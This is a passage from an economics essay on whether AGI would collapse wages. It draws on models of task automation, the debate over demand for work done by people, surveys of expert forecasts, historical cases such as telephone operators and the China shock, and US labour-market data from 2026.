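The effect on labour as a whole depends on the last few tasks. In Jones and Tonetti's model, if 5 percent of tasks always need a person, unlimited machine work on the other 95 percent raises output about 3.6 times. Workers end up with nearly all of national income, and growth slows to the rate at which people themselves improve. If machines can do the last 5 percent too, workers' share falls to zero. Jones and Tonetti suggest that people may keep some tasks for at least several decades, such as running a kindergarten or calming a confused patient with dementia at night. But AGI, by definition, could do these as well. The only tasks that would still need a person are those for which customers insist on one or the law requires one.

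### Work that people want a person to do

In *What will be scarce?* (April 2026), the economist Imas thinks customers will quite often insist that a person do the work. He argues that as machines make ordinary goods cheap, people will spend more on what he calls the relational sector, which covers goods and services valued partly because a person made or provided them, such as teaching, nursing, therapy, live music and handmade clothes. A month after the essay appeared, The Irish Times (2026) reported in *Will AI turn us all into hipsters and artisans* that Google DeepMind had just made Imas its director of AGI economics.

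If he is right, the cost of compute would no longer cap pay in this work, because a machine could not supply what the customer wants. His view contradicts Restrepo's assumption that enough compute can make up for the lack of a human touch.

Imas relies partly on history. About 40 percent of American workers farmed in 1900, and less than 2 percent do now. People can eat only so much, so as their incomes grew, they spent the extra money on other things. Imas cites research by Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri, who attribute more than three-quarters of such shifts between sectors to rising incomes and the rest to changing prices. The richest fifth of American households spend 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth overall, and the gap is much wider for restaurant meals, entertainment and education.

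Imas also has evidence from experiments. In one, people would pay about twice as much for a product once they learned that some others, chosen at random, could not have it. In another, people bid for art prints with different descriptions of how much AI had been involved. Being the only copy added 44 percent to the value of a print made by a person, but only 21 percent to the value of one generated by AI. Imas concludes that people see AI's work as something that anyone could have more of.

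These experiments are about exclusivity, though, and machines can supply some of that too, since the AI prints still gained 21 percent from being unique. Buying art also differs from choosing a nurse, whom patients may want mainly for competence. Imas notes that his broad relational categories already employ nearly 50 million Americans. Most of them do jobs that no machine can yet do as well, so the figure is little help in estimating how many customers would turn down a better machine.

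Evidence from outside the laboratory supports both sides. Starbucks introduced machines in its cafes, decided this was a mistake, and is now hiring more baristas per shop. Susskind observes that chess has become hugely popular even though computers play it far better than any person. But he notes that automated checkouts have replaced friendly cashiers and online programs have replaced many tax accountants. Customers apparently cared more about paying quickly and filing their taxes than about the person who helped them.

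Susskind expects people to weigh the human touch against quality, so few would insist on a human doctor if machines became much better. People might even come to admire music because an AI composed it. He thinks moral objections could last longer. Someone who believes that only a human may sentence another to prison will not change their mind because a machine gives fairer sentences. But such objections protect only jobs that carry this kind of authority, and many people may still care about fairer sentences.

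### Will richer people buy more human work?

Trammell examines the long run in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), written for a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI. He begins with an example that favours Imas. Let a person's satisfaction be

u = 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

where K is the quantity of machine-made goods and L the quantity of human work. Machine-made goods can provide up to 10 units of satisfaction and human work only up to 1, so this is someone who cares much more about machine-made goods. But as K grows, yet more of it becomes almost worthless, while human work remains scarce. If L stays at 1, spending shifts as follows.

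| Machine-made goods per person | Share of spending on human work |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9% |
| 5 | 52% |
| 10 | 99% |

Even so, Trammell doubts that human work will keep a large share of spending. Other things will also stay scarce, including natural beaches and historical artefacts. Countries at war might spend without limit to outdo each other's machines, and some people will always want more years of life. Human service also takes up the customer's time. Many passengers already prefer a driverless taxi, and a rich person with that preference would not choose a taxi with a human driver even if the ride were free.

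His strongest objection is that technology keeps creating new things to buy. In a comment under Imas's essay, he observes that the rich have spent more than the poor on human performers since the Dark Ages. We are now hundreds of times richer than people were then, but we still spend almost nothing on performers, presumably because we can buy so much else. In the United States, wages in all of arts, entertainment and recreation come to less than 0.6 percent of GDP. What today's billionaires buy may therefore be a poor guide to what everyone will buy once they are that rich.

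Imas answers that performers are a small part of what he means, and that care and education matter much more. He also argues that craftsmen lost their customers because most households were too poor to turn down a cheaper machine-made shirt, which would change if everyone were rich. But he does not claim that labour will keep its present share of income, and he is less hopeful about poor countries that depend on exporting ordinary goods. The two men disagree mainly about what share of spending will go to work done by people.

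### What it would take once AI is better at everything

People would still have paid work through comparative advantage, as long as hiring them cost less than the compute needed to replace them. The work would support a worker only if that compute cost more than the worker needs to live on. New tasks would help only if people could learn them long before AI did, or if customers wanted a person to do them.

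A preference for human work could support wages on its own, and the more output grows, the smaller the share of spending this would require. If wages start at 60 percent of output and output then grows a hundredfold, 0.6 percent of spending would pay the same total wages. Americans now spend about that share on wages in the arts and recreation. Even if Trammell is right that labour's share will become tiny, people could still earn as much in total as they do today.

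A preference for human work would benefit most workers only if the money spent on it reached them, and that money could easily go mostly to a few famous performers rather than to millions of carers. The customers would also need incomes of their own. If a small number of people owned the machines, everyone else's job would depend on what those owners chose to buy.

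## What decides whether job losses come slowly or suddenly

Even if enough work remains for people, they need time to move into it. Suppose an occupation employs 100,000 people, spread evenly over careers of 40 years, so 2,500 retire each year. If the number of jobs falls by 2 percent a year, employers can cut those jobs by hiring fewer beginners, and young people who see few openings will train for something else. The occupation could lose half its jobs in 34 years without layoffs. But if a fifth of the jobs disappear in one year, employers have to lay off 17,500 people even after retirements, and many of them will have skills that nobody else will pay for.

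The speed depends partly on how AI improves and partly on how long investors and employers take to act on it.

### A race between automation and investment

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Korinek and Suh divide all work into very small tasks, such as recognising the expression on a student's face. They rank the tasks by complexity, meaning how much computing a machine needs to do them. At any moment machines can do every task up to some level of complexity, and that level rises exponentially. New occupations don't protect workers from automation in this model, because a new job such as writing prompts for AI only combines old tasks in a new way.

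Machines do the tasks they can, people do the rest, and output requires all of them. People earn more than machines as long as

K/L > Φ/(1 − Φ)

where K is the number of machines, L is the number of workers, and Φ is the share of tasks that machines can do. With 400 machines and 100 workers, the limit is 80 percent. At that point 400 machines cover four-fifths of the tasks and 100 workers cover one-fifth, so people are no scarcer than machines. The table applies the model to this economy and to one with 900 machines, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between tasks and machines that each do as much as one worker.

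| Share of tasks machines can do | Output with 400 machines | Wage | Output with 900 machines | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 1.0 | 100 | 1.0 |
| 60% | 400 | 2.6 | 500 | 4.0 |
| 80% | 500 | 1.0 | 900 | 3.2 |
| 90% | 500 | 1.0 | 1,000 | 1.0 |
| 100% | 500 | 1.0 | 1,000 | 1.0 |

Automation raises wages at first, because plentiful machines can help with more of the work. Later it lowers them, because people crowd into the few tasks that are left. Investment in more machines can postpone the fall. When machines can do 80 percent of tasks, the wage more than triples if the number of machines grows from 400 to 900. Once machines can do every task, adding more no longer raises wages.

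If some tasks will always be too complex for machines, automation can continue indefinitely, and its effect on wages depends on its speed. With Korinek and Suh's numbers, wages grow by 2 percent a year if machines take over 1 percent of the remaining human tasks each year. Wages grow fastest, by 18 percent a year, if machines take over 9 percent. At higher rates of automation, investors struggle to build machines fast enough to keep workers scarce, and wages collapse if machines take over more than 18 percent of the remaining tasks each year. These limits are generous, because the parameters imply that people invest 56 percent of everything they produce. If they invested 30 percent, the stock of machines would grow by only 5 percent a year, and automation faster than that would make wages collapse.

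But a human brain can do only so much computing, so there may be a limit to how complex a task people can do. If so, wages collapse once machines can do tasks at that limit, however much people invest. The two AGI scenarios below assume such a limit. Their dates come from Geoffrey Hinton, who estimated in May 2023 that AGI was 5 to 20 years away.

| Scenario | Pace of automation | Wages |
|---|---|---|
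| Business as usual | Machines take over 1% of the remaining human tasks each year | Grow about as fast as output, at roughly 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | Machines can do everything in 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| Aggressive AGI | Machines can do everything in 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Machines take over many tasks quickly, but some always remain | Collapse, then start growing again around year 9 |

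All four simulations start with machines doing 61 percent of tasks and 4.6 units of capital per worker. If nobody invested in more capital, people would stop being scarce when machines could do 82 percent of tasks, which would take 11 years in the baseline scenario and less than 3 in the aggressive one. Investment delays the collapse until after year 14 in the baseline scenario, but barely delays it in the aggressive one.

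The last scenario may be the most instructive for policy, because its workers need help for most of a decade and then recover. Someone who saw wages falling in year 2 could not tell whether this scenario or the aggressive one was under way. Korinek concludes that policy has to adapt as the evidence comes in.

Scarce minerals would make all of this worse. If they account for 10 percent of output, wages peak after about 10 years even under business as usual. Automated research could help by raising the productivity of both people and machines.

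### Why wages collapse here but not in Restrepo's model

Restrepo's guarantee is only that total wages will not fall below what they would be in an economy with no compute, so the wage collapse in Korinek and Suh's model does not contradict it. In the first table above, the wage is 1 both before any automation and after full automation, so workers end up no worse off than they would be without machines.

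But workers in Korinek and Suh's model, like people today, already have machines to work with, and they earn extra because only they can do the 39 percent of tasks that machines can't. The model's starting values imply a wage of 1.40. Full automation makes workers as replaceable as machines and cuts the wage by 64 percent to 0.50, which is also what they would earn with no machines.

The size of the fall is uncertain, because it depends on a productivity figure that Korinek and Suh chose for illustration.

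### When compute is scarce and when algorithms are

Restrepo also asks how an economy would reach full automation, and finds two very different paths. For example, an accountant might earn $400 a day, and a machine might need 50 units of compute to do the accountant's hardest task.

Suppose first that firms know how to automate the task, but 50 units of compute rent for $1,000 a day. The accountant's job is safe for now. As more data centres open, the rent falls, and when it reaches $400 firms start using machines. The accountant's pay then falls gradually with the rent. Pay may also dip temporarily before that, each time compute takes over one of the accountant's easier tasks. Total wages rise throughout, because compute makes the remaining human work more valuable.

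Now suppose compute is already plentiful, and 50 units rent for $100, but nobody knows how to automate the task, so the accountant still earns $400. On the day someone finds the algorithm, the wage falls to $100. Restrepo shows that every group of workers suffers such a drop when it loses its last task. Losing an earlier task can raise or lower the group's pay, depending on how much the machine adds to output. Inequality may rise sharply during the transition, since people whose work nobody can yet automate earn large premiums.

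An AI breakthrough could take years to reach most of the workers it affects, unless there is already enough spare compute to replace them. Korinek and Suh point out that when an algorithm suddenly makes many tasks automatable, the compute to run it on all of them does not yet exist. People keep doing the work while companies build data centres, and wages decline as the new capacity comes into use. Korinek and Suh suggest that the rapid rise of language models may be an example.

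### How quickly firms would adopt it

Both models assume that firms automate as soon as doing so is profitable. Many economists expect them to take much longer. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked 69 economists to explain their forecasts. Their most common reason for expecting modest growth, even from powerful AI, was slow and uneven adoption. Electrification, cars and personal computers all took decades to show up clearly in productivity. Firms have to retool and reorganise, regulators may object, and power plants and robot factories take years to build. The economists expected generative AI to assist with 10 percent of American working hours in 2030, up from about 3 percent in 2024, and with only 24 percent even if AI progressed very rapidly.

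One reply is that AI agents could do much of the adapting. A factory owner who bought an electric motor still had to find people to redesign the factory around it. A firm that buys an AI agent can have it learn the firm's software, write any missing code and work out a new division of labour. The most advanced AI that the economists considered could run a company as well as a very good chief executive. Reorganising companies is part of that job, so it is hard to see why reorganisation would remain slow. New firms could also use agents from the start and take customers from firms that were slow to change.

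Agents can do little about some of the other delays. They cannot sign a prescription where the law requires a doctor, and physical work still needs robots that someone has to build. I therefore expect office work to change much faster than plumbing or nursing.

Delay can also make the change more abrupt. If accountants kept AI out of their profession by law for ten years, compute would keep getting cheaper, and their pay would fall further when the law ended. But a quarter of them would have retired by then, and few young people would have trained to replace them.

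### What forecasters expect

Besides the economists, Karger and colleagues surveyed 52 people from AI companies and policy institutes, 38 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and 401 members of the public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026. It described three levels of ability that AI might reach by the end of 2030, whether or not anyone was using it.

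- **Slow:** AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day, but rarely solves difficult research problems. Robots can load a dishwasher in some homes.
- **Moderate:** AI can do almost all software jobs of up to five days. Robotaxis can drive anywhere a person can.
- **Rapid:** AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and compresses years of research into months or days.

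Economists in the survey gave the slow scenario an average chance of 39 percent, the moderate one 47 percent and the rapid one 14 percent. They then answered questions about the labour force participation rate, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one. It was 62.6 percent at the start of 2025.

| Group | Participation in 2050, all things considered | Participation in 2050 after rapid progress | Annual GDP growth in the late 2040s after rapid progress |
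|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 58.3% | 55.0% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 60.0% | 54.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 58.2% | 54.6% | 4.0% |
| Public | 60.0% | 57.7% | 4.5% |

AI accounts for roughly half of the fall in participation to 55 percent, or about 10 million jobs, according to Karger and colleagues. Most of the rest reflects an ageing population. These median forecasts are surprisingly mild for a world in which machines have outperformed people at most tasks for twenty years, but the economists are very uncertain. Their combined answers imply about a 14 percent chance that participation would fall below 45 percent.

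Economists who agreed about what AI would be able to do still disagreed about how it would affect jobs. That disagreement accounts for 40 percent of the variance in their forecasts of labor force participation in 2050, while disagreement about the pace of AI progress accounts for 0.2 percent. The 40 percent figure may be somewhat too high, because economists reading the same scenario could have imagined AI with different abilities. Karger and colleagues also suspect that the historical charts shown beside the questions led economists to forecast values closer to those of the past.

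By December 2026, AI had passed the slow scenario, at least in software. In August 2025, the longest software tasks AI could complete at least half the time took people a little over two hours, according to a figure in the survey. AI agents now often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

The rapid scenario requires robots that can fix the plumbing in any home in the world, and this is probably the main obstacle to it. Even so, a 14 percent chance now looks low to me. Karger and colleagues report that another panel, surveyed in February 2026, gave rapid progress a higher chance. But that panel's economic forecasts were similar, so expecting faster progress does not by itself lead people to expect many more job losses.

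### When slowing automation is worth its cost

If sudden losses do the most harm, a government might try to slow them down. Lehr and Restrepo (2024), in *Optimal Gradualism*, work out when that would help. In their model, machines enter some kinds of work and push wages there down to the cost of the machine, and workers leave only gradually. For routine jobs in the United States, such as data entry and welding, they estimate that 2.7 percent of workers left each year after 1985. At that rate, half would still be in those jobs 25 years later.

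They calculate that the best response would have been a tax on automation technology of 7.5 to 10 percent from 1985 to 1995, then phased out. The tax would have turned a welfare loss of 1 to 3 percent for the affected workers into a gain of up to 1 percent.

A small tax on machines does little damage to output because firms give up only the machines that would have saved them very little. Suppose a job pays $100 and a machine arrives that can do it for $80, so the wage falls to $80. A 10 percent tax raises the cost of using the machine, and therefore the wage, to $88. The government collects $8 on each machine still in use and can give the money to households. If engineers had instead built a worse machine that cost $88 to run, the wage would be the same, but the extra $8 would be wasted. This is why Lehr and Restrepo favour a temporary tax but find no gain from slower technical progress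 itself.

The case for taxing automation assumes that workers are slow to move into other work and that the government cannot tell who lost work to a machine. If it could, paying those people directly would be better. Beraja and Zorzi add in *Inefficient Automation* that displaced workers often cannot borrow to get through the transition. Firms ignore this when they decide to automate, so they automate too much even if the only goal is efficiency.

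All of this assumes that displaced workers can move to other jobs. Full automation would leave no unaffected jobs to move to, and a tax meant to give workers time to move would have to become permanent. Korinek and Suh simulate a government that starts holding back automation in year 14 of their baseline scenario. Wages keep growing instead of collapsing, but the economy eventually gives up almost 100 percent of what it could have produced. Long before then, it would be cheaper to let the machines work and pay people out of the proceeds.

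### Which policies the respondents supported

Karger and colleagues also asked about six policies. The effects below are the economists' median forecasts for 2030, given as a range where they depended on how fast AI improved.

| Policy | Effect on participation, in percentage points | Economists in favour | Public in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining worth up to $25,000 a year for two years | +0.5 to +1 | 72% | 79% |
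| Unemployment benefits of 75% of former pay for 18 months, plus wage insurance | 0 | 62% | 64% |
| A federal programme to speed up AI, costing 0.4% of GDP a year | 0 | 56% | 45% |
| UBI of $1,000 a month, paid for by a 15% value-added tax | −2 | 37% | 48% |
| A tax on heavy users of electricity for AI, paid out to consumers | 0 | 31% | 55% |
| A guaranteed job at $15 an hour or more | +1 to +2 | 14% | 57% |

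Economists expected only retraining and the federal AI programme to raise annual GDP growth, by 0.1 to 0.3 percentage points. They supported the job guarantee least, even though they expected it to raise labour-force participation the most, so participation was clearly not their only concern.

The survey asked whether people supported each policy without specifying a scenario, so the economists' answers mostly reflect the slower progress they thought more likely. Several wrote that retraining might not keep up if AI learned new work faster than people could. The economists also forecast that, in the rapid scenario, labor force participation would fall by more than 3 percentage points by 2030 and retraining would recover only about 1 point of that.

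## What earlier waves of job loss did to workers

Economies have so far replaced the jobs that machines took, which is the main historical reason to expect them to adjust to AI. But a town can regain all its jobs even if the people who lost them never find work that pays as well, so we need separate evidence on the number of jobs and on what happens to displaced workers.

### Britain's first industrial workers

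Industrialisation made British workers much richer, but it took a long time. Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, compared growth in output per worker with growth in the average real wage (pay adjusted for the cost of living).

| Period | Output per worker | Real wage |
|---|---|---|
| 1780–1840 | +46% | +12% |
| 1840–1900 | +90% | +123% |

The pause is named after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English workers in an 1845 book. It was worst from 1800 to 1830, when real wages did not grow. Someone who started work at 15 in 1800 was 45 before average pay began to rise. Meanwhile, profits rose from about 20 percent of national income in the late eighteenth century to over 40 percent by the middle of the nineteenth.

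Allen argues that wages at first lagged behind output because the new industries needed capital and workers in nearly fixed proportions. Each new job required equipment, as well as housing and streets in a growing town. He puts the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour at about 0.2, so more of one was of little use without more of the other. Capital was scarce at first, and its owners received most of the gains from new inventions. They saved and invested about a fifth of their profits, while workers saved almost nothing. By the middle of the century there was enough capital to match the new technology, and wages began to keep pace with output.

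Historians dispute both the facts and the explanation. Gregory Clark believes that wages grew faster and output more slowly than Allen estimates, which would make workers the main winners. Allen finds Clark's data unconvincing. Others attribute the pause in wage growth to bad harvests, the Napoleonic Wars and the Corn Laws, which kept food expensive until 1846. Allen answers that his model reproduces the pause, and the date it ended, without any of these events. That makes his account plausible but does not prove that food prices had no effect.

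We need records that follow individuals to learn what happened to a hand-loom weaver after the power loom arrived, because national averages don't show this either.

### American telephone operators

In 1920, telephone operator was one of the most common jobs for American women. Operators connected each call by plugging wires into a switchboard. Over the next twenty years, AT&T installed mechanical switches in more than half of the US network so callers could dial for themselves.

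In *Answering the Call of Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2024) used differences in when similar cities got dial telephone service. Lawrence, Massachusetts, got it in 1924, but Lowell, a similar manufacturing town ten miles away, waited until 1939. They collected these dates from company archives and local newspapers, then used census records from more than 2,800 small cities to compare young women's work before and after the change.

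When telephone exchanges were automated, the number of young operators fell by 50 to 80 percent almost immediately. Only about 2 percent of young women with jobs had been operators at any one time, but turnover was high, so automation may have taken away a first job from 10 to 15 percent of some age groups. But Feigenbaum and Gross found no fall in employment among the young women who reached working age afterwards. More of them became typists and secretaries, often in industries that had not employed any before, and others took lower-paid work in restaurants.

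This is good evidence that employers find new uses for available workers. But the estimates are too imprecise to rule out, by the usual standards, that employment fell by as much as the number of operator jobs lost. The recovery also seems to have been weaker in manufacturing cities and in places the Great Depression had hit hard.

Women who were already operators did worse. The researchers linked census records to family trees on a genealogy website so they could follow women whose names changed when they married. They compared operators in cities with and without dial service, and checked the results against similar working women from the same neighbourhoods. Ten years later, operators who had been over 25 were about 7 percentage points less likely to have a job if their city had switched to dial. Among operators of all ages who still worked, the switch left them in occupations that typically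 paid about 5 percent less. These effects might have been larger if fewer women of the time had left work when they married.

Leontief's figures show the decline in the number of operators, but not how many were out of work a year later. In a small government survey from 1933, 18 of 78 displaced operators were back with the telephone company after a year, and 33 had found work elsewhere. Many had been unemployed in between and now earned less.

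AT&T automated its telephone operators' work suddenly in each city but slowly across the country. In *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (2021), Feigenbaum and Gross note that inventors had developed mechanical switching in the 1880s, and that AT&T took nearly a century to complete the change. Because the company operated nationally and had plenty of warning, it could move some operators to other exchanges, and it asked local businesses to hire others.

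### The China shock

Cheap imports can affect a factory worker much as a machine does, because someone else now supplies the same product for less. US imports from China surged after China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. Autor, Dorn and Hanson found in an earlier review, *The China shock*, that the harm was most visible in places whose industries competed with those imports.

*Places versus people* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) used Census Bureau records to follow places and workers from 2000 to 2019. It measured each area's exposure by how much Chinese imports had grown in the area's industries. Imports can also rise because Americans want to buy more, so it used China's exports to eight other rich countries to isolate the part that came from China's growing capacity. The table gives the effect of one standard deviation more exposure, a typical difference between areas.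 The job figures are relative to the working-age population in 2000.

| Effect of greater exposure, in percentage points | By 2010 | By 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing jobs | −0.8 | −1.4 |
| Other jobs | +0.5 | +3.5 |
| All jobs | −0.3 | +2.1 |
| Share of working-age people with a job | −1.4 | −1.0 |

The loss of 1.4 points means that about one manufacturing job in seven disappeared. By 2019 the exposed areas had more than made up for these losses, but their populations had grown even faster, so a smaller share of people had work. The estimate for that share is uncertain, and the true effect in 2019 could be zero. All the figures compare more exposed areas with less exposed ones, so they do not measure how many jobs the whole country lost or gained.

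Young people starting work and immigrants taking their first American jobs accounted for most of the recovery. More than half of the new jobs were in health care and education, and most of the rest were in shops, restaurants and hotels. Women got nearly three-quarters of the net gain in jobs, and about three-fifths of the gain was in the bottom third of the national earnings distribution.

Among people who had worked in manufacturing in 2000, those in more exposed areas had an employment rate almost 1 percentage point lower by 2010. Most of that gap had closed by 2019, but these workers were less likely to move up into well-paid jobs, and Autor and colleagues conclude that they never fully made up their lost earnings. Those who had been badly paid to begin with suffered most.

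Exposed manufacturing workers became less likely to take a job in another area, although economic theory predicts that people will leave a place when its jobs disappear. Autor and colleagues suggest that as these workers aged and retired, Social Security and Medicare, the public pension and health programmes for older Americans, paid for many of the new jobs in health care. They have not tested this idea. If it is right, the local recovery depended partly on transfers from the rest of the country.

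### What a mass layoff costs

Studies of mass layoffs, whatever their cause, provide the most direct measurements of lost pay. *Long-term earnings losses of high-seniority displaced workers* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 1993) compares the earnings of Pennsylvanians who left firms that had shrunk by 30 percent or more with the earnings of those who kept their jobs. Both groups had been with the same employer for at least six years by 1980. These are the average yearly earnings, in 1987 dollars, for people displaced at the end of 1981.

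| | 1974–79 | 1986 |
|---|---|---|
| Displaced workers | $21,868 | $19,759 |
| Workers who kept their jobs | $24,672 | $27,767 |
| Gap | $2,804 | $8,008 |

The earnings gap between displaced workers and those who kept their jobs grew by about $5,200, nearly a quarter of what the displaced workers used to earn. Less than half of this was a fall in their pay, and the rest was raises they would probably have received if they had stayed. Workers displaced in other years had similar losses five years after leaving, and even those who found a new job in the same industry lost a lot. Some of their skills may have been useful only to their old employer, and some workers had probably earned more than other firms would pay for the same work.

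These estimates leave out the quarter of departing workers who never reappeared in the state's earnings records. Some had moved away and others were probably unemployed. Counting all of them as earning nothing would add about 15 percentage points to the loss. But workers with this much seniority made up only about 18 percent of displaced Americans, and they had more to lose than most. Losses in Pennsylvania may also have been unusually large. *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers Revisited* puts the loss in Connecticut at more than 30 percent initially but no more than 15 percent after six years.

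Davis and von Wachter (2011), in *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss*, used national Social Security records to estimate how much men with at least three years in their job lost in earnings over the twenty years after a mass layoff, counting later years for less. Men who lost their jobs when unemployment was below 6 percent lost the equivalent of 1.4 years of their old pay. When unemployment was above 8 percent, they lost 2.8 years. For a man who had earned $50,000 a year, those losses come to $70,000 and $140,000.

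American employers were laying off about 9 million people a quarter in 2011, and Davis and von Wachter think many of these layoffs, perhaps most, caused little hardship. But the difference between good times and bad matters for AI, because if it displaced people in many occupations at once, they would all be looking for work at the same time, and each would probably lose more than someone displaced alone.

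The harm can extend beyond pay. *Job Displacement and Mortality* (2009) matched the work histories of men in Pennsylvania to death records and found that displaced workers can have higher death rates. Job loss may also harm workers' children. Scholars Strategy Network's *The Human Downsides of Job Loss in Good Times and Bad* describes a Canadian study of people who were 11 to 14 when their fathers lost a job. As young adults, they earned 9 percent less than their peers.

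### How jobs came back without the people who lost them

In both American cases, employment recovered largely because people entering the workforce chose other jobs. A girl leaving school in 1930 could train as a typist without giving anything up. An operator of 35 had to start again at the bottom, and her skills and seniority were of little use to other employers. The same was true of a furniture worker in 2005, who might also have owned a house in a town where house prices were falling.

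This kind of recovery takes about as long as one generation takes to replace another. The areas most exposed to Chinese imports needed more than a decade to regain the jobs they had lost, and many of their former factory workers had reached retirement age by then. High total employment is therefore weak evidence that displaced workers are doing well. A government that wanted to compensate them would have to look at how their own earnings had changed.

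### Would AGI follow the same pattern?

Each of these recoveries depended on work that the new competitor could not do. A mechanical switch could connect a call but not type a letter, and a factory in China could not nurse a patient in Ohio. AGI could do both the switching and the typing, and with capable robots it could also do the nursing. Young people, who led the earlier recoveries, could no longer avoid the competition by choosing a different occupation.

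The British recovery depended on a similar condition, that new machines were of little use without workers, so investment eventually raised wages. If machines could fully replace workers, as in Leontief's comparison with horses, further investment would not make labour scarce again, however much of their profits the owners saved.

Earlier shocks were also smaller. Manufacturing provided about 14 percent of American jobs in 2000, and most of those jobs survived. Feigenbaum and Gross accept that AI could affect a much larger share of work than the automation of telephone switching did. But they point out that operators lost their jobs more abruptly than most workers now at risk probably will, and that local economies still coped. This is a fair reason for optimism if AI takes over one occupation at a time, but it is weak evidence about what would happen if AI took over most occupations together.

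The usual reply to warnings of lasting job loss is that people have made them before. Ricardo, Malthus and Marx each expected wages to stay flat as capitalism developed, and Engels published *The Condition of the Working Class in England* at about the time British wages began to catch up with productivity. When telephone switchboards closed, nobody could have listed the jobs that the operators' daughters would do. So our inability to think of new jobs does not show that work will run out.

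But AGI could do any new jobs too. The earlier false alarms were about machines that could do only some of what people do. They are a reason to doubt anyone who says AGI has arrived or soon will, but we cannot infer from them what would happen to wages if it did arrive.

Experts have also underestimated the harm to workers. Autor and colleagues recall that for almost twenty years after Chinese exports took off in the early 1990s, many economists and policymakers kept believing that American workers were adjusting well.

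## What the labour market shows by late 2026

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within one to five years. Eighteen months later, unemployment in the United States is 4.0 percent. But several studies find that employers are hiring fewer young people for the office jobs AI does best, and economists disagree about how much of the decline AI has caused.

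### Low unemployment and slow hiring

Most of the totals below come from the US Labor Department. *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) gives the figures for November and for the past year, and *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) gives the others.

| Measure | Latest figure |
|---|---|
| Unemployment rate, November | 4.0% |
| Change in the number of jobs, November | −6,000 (analysts expected about +90,000) |
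| Change in the labour force over the past year | −1 million |
| Hourly pay over the past year | +3.0%, while prices rose 3.7% |
| Hires, September | 5.4 million, or 3.4% of jobs |
| Layoffs, September | 1.6 million, or 1% of jobs |
| New claims for unemployment benefits, early November | 195,000 a week, the lowest four-week average on record |

Unemployment fell slightly in November because people left the labour force. Carl Weinberg, an economist whom Rainey quotes, thinks employers have stopped adding jobs because almost everyone who wants one already has one. But pay has fallen behind prices, which suggests that demand for workers is weak too. If a shortage of workers were the only cause, pay should be rising quickly as employers compete for them.

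When pay rises more slowly than prices, the labour share falls unless output per hour falls as well. But a lower labour share would not by itself suggest that AI was the cause, since Autor and Kausik found that the share fell over a period that ended in 2019.

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, counts the job cuts employers announce and the reasons they give. Employers announced 75,321 cuts in November, 71 percent more than in October (Blumenfeld, *Challenger Report*, 2026), and attributed 28 percent of them to AI. Total cuts in the first eleven months were still 41 percent lower than a year earlier (Inland News Today, *November layoffs highest in years, report says*, 2026). Employers attributed 142,393 of the cuts over those eleven months, about a fifth, to AI (中财网, a Chinese financial news site, *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临*, 2026).

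The job cuts attributed to AI are small next to ordinary turnover. At September's rate, American employers lay off about 17.6 million people in eleven months, so those cuts would be less than 1 percent of the total. The count is also a poor measure of what AI has done. Employers choose which reason to give, and blaming AI may sound better to investors than admitting to weak sales. Some of the plans run for years. Procter & Gamble, for example, intends to shrink its supply-chain staff by 20 to 30 percent by 2030. The count also leaves out jobs that employers never fill, which is where researchers have found the clearest changes.

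### Fewer young people in exposed jobs

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) uses monthly payroll records for millions of workers from ADP, the largest American provider of payroll software. It ranks occupations by exposure to AI, meaning how much of the work a language model could do or speed up. Software developers and customer service representatives are highly exposed, and nursing aides are not. The paper follows employment from November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

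The latest results run to June 2026. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) compares people aged 22 to 25 in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI with people of the same age in the other three-fifths.

| Employment of people aged 22–25 | November 2022 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| More exposed occupations | 100 | 89 |
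| Less exposed occupations | 100 | 110 |

The exposed group would have reached 110 if it had kept pace. At 89, it is 19 percent short, compared with 15 percent a year earlier. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and the researchers see no widespread job loss across the economy. The gap arose mainly because employers hired fewer young people, while departures played a smaller part. It is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them. Employment has held steady or grown in occupations where people use AI more as a helper.

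One possible explanation is that young people in exposed jobs happen to work for struggling firms, such as software companies hurt by high interest rates. To test this, the researchers compared workers within the same firm at the same time. In the 2025 version, employment of young people in the most exposed jobs had still fallen by 16 percent relative to the least exposed. This test became less convincing after the researchers improved their data in 2026. The new estimates still showed a relative decline, but they depended more on how the researchers set up the calculation.

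Brynjolfsson and colleagues also report that the gap shrinks when they account for education, that it is larger in the ADP records than in national surveys, and that some of the divergence began before generative AI was in wide use. They therefore call their findings early indicators and do not claim to have measured AI's causal effect.

Earlier waves of job loss did most harm to people in mid-career, but this one seems to be hurting beginners most. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that language models are good at knowledge people can write down and teach, which is most of what a new graduate has to offer, and worse at what people learn through practice. If they are right, experience protects workers only until AI acquires the same skills. Meanwhile, young people who can't get hired can't gain that experience.

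### Longer searches for work

Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), economists at Anthropic, looked at unemployment, which they consider the most direct sign of economic harm. They measured a job's exposure to AI by what people already use AI for. A task counts if a language model could make it at least twice as fast and enough people use Claude, Anthropic's model, for it at work. Tasks that people hand over entirely to Claude count in full, and tasks they do with its help count half. By this measure, AI covers 75 percent of a computer programmer's work and none of a cook's.

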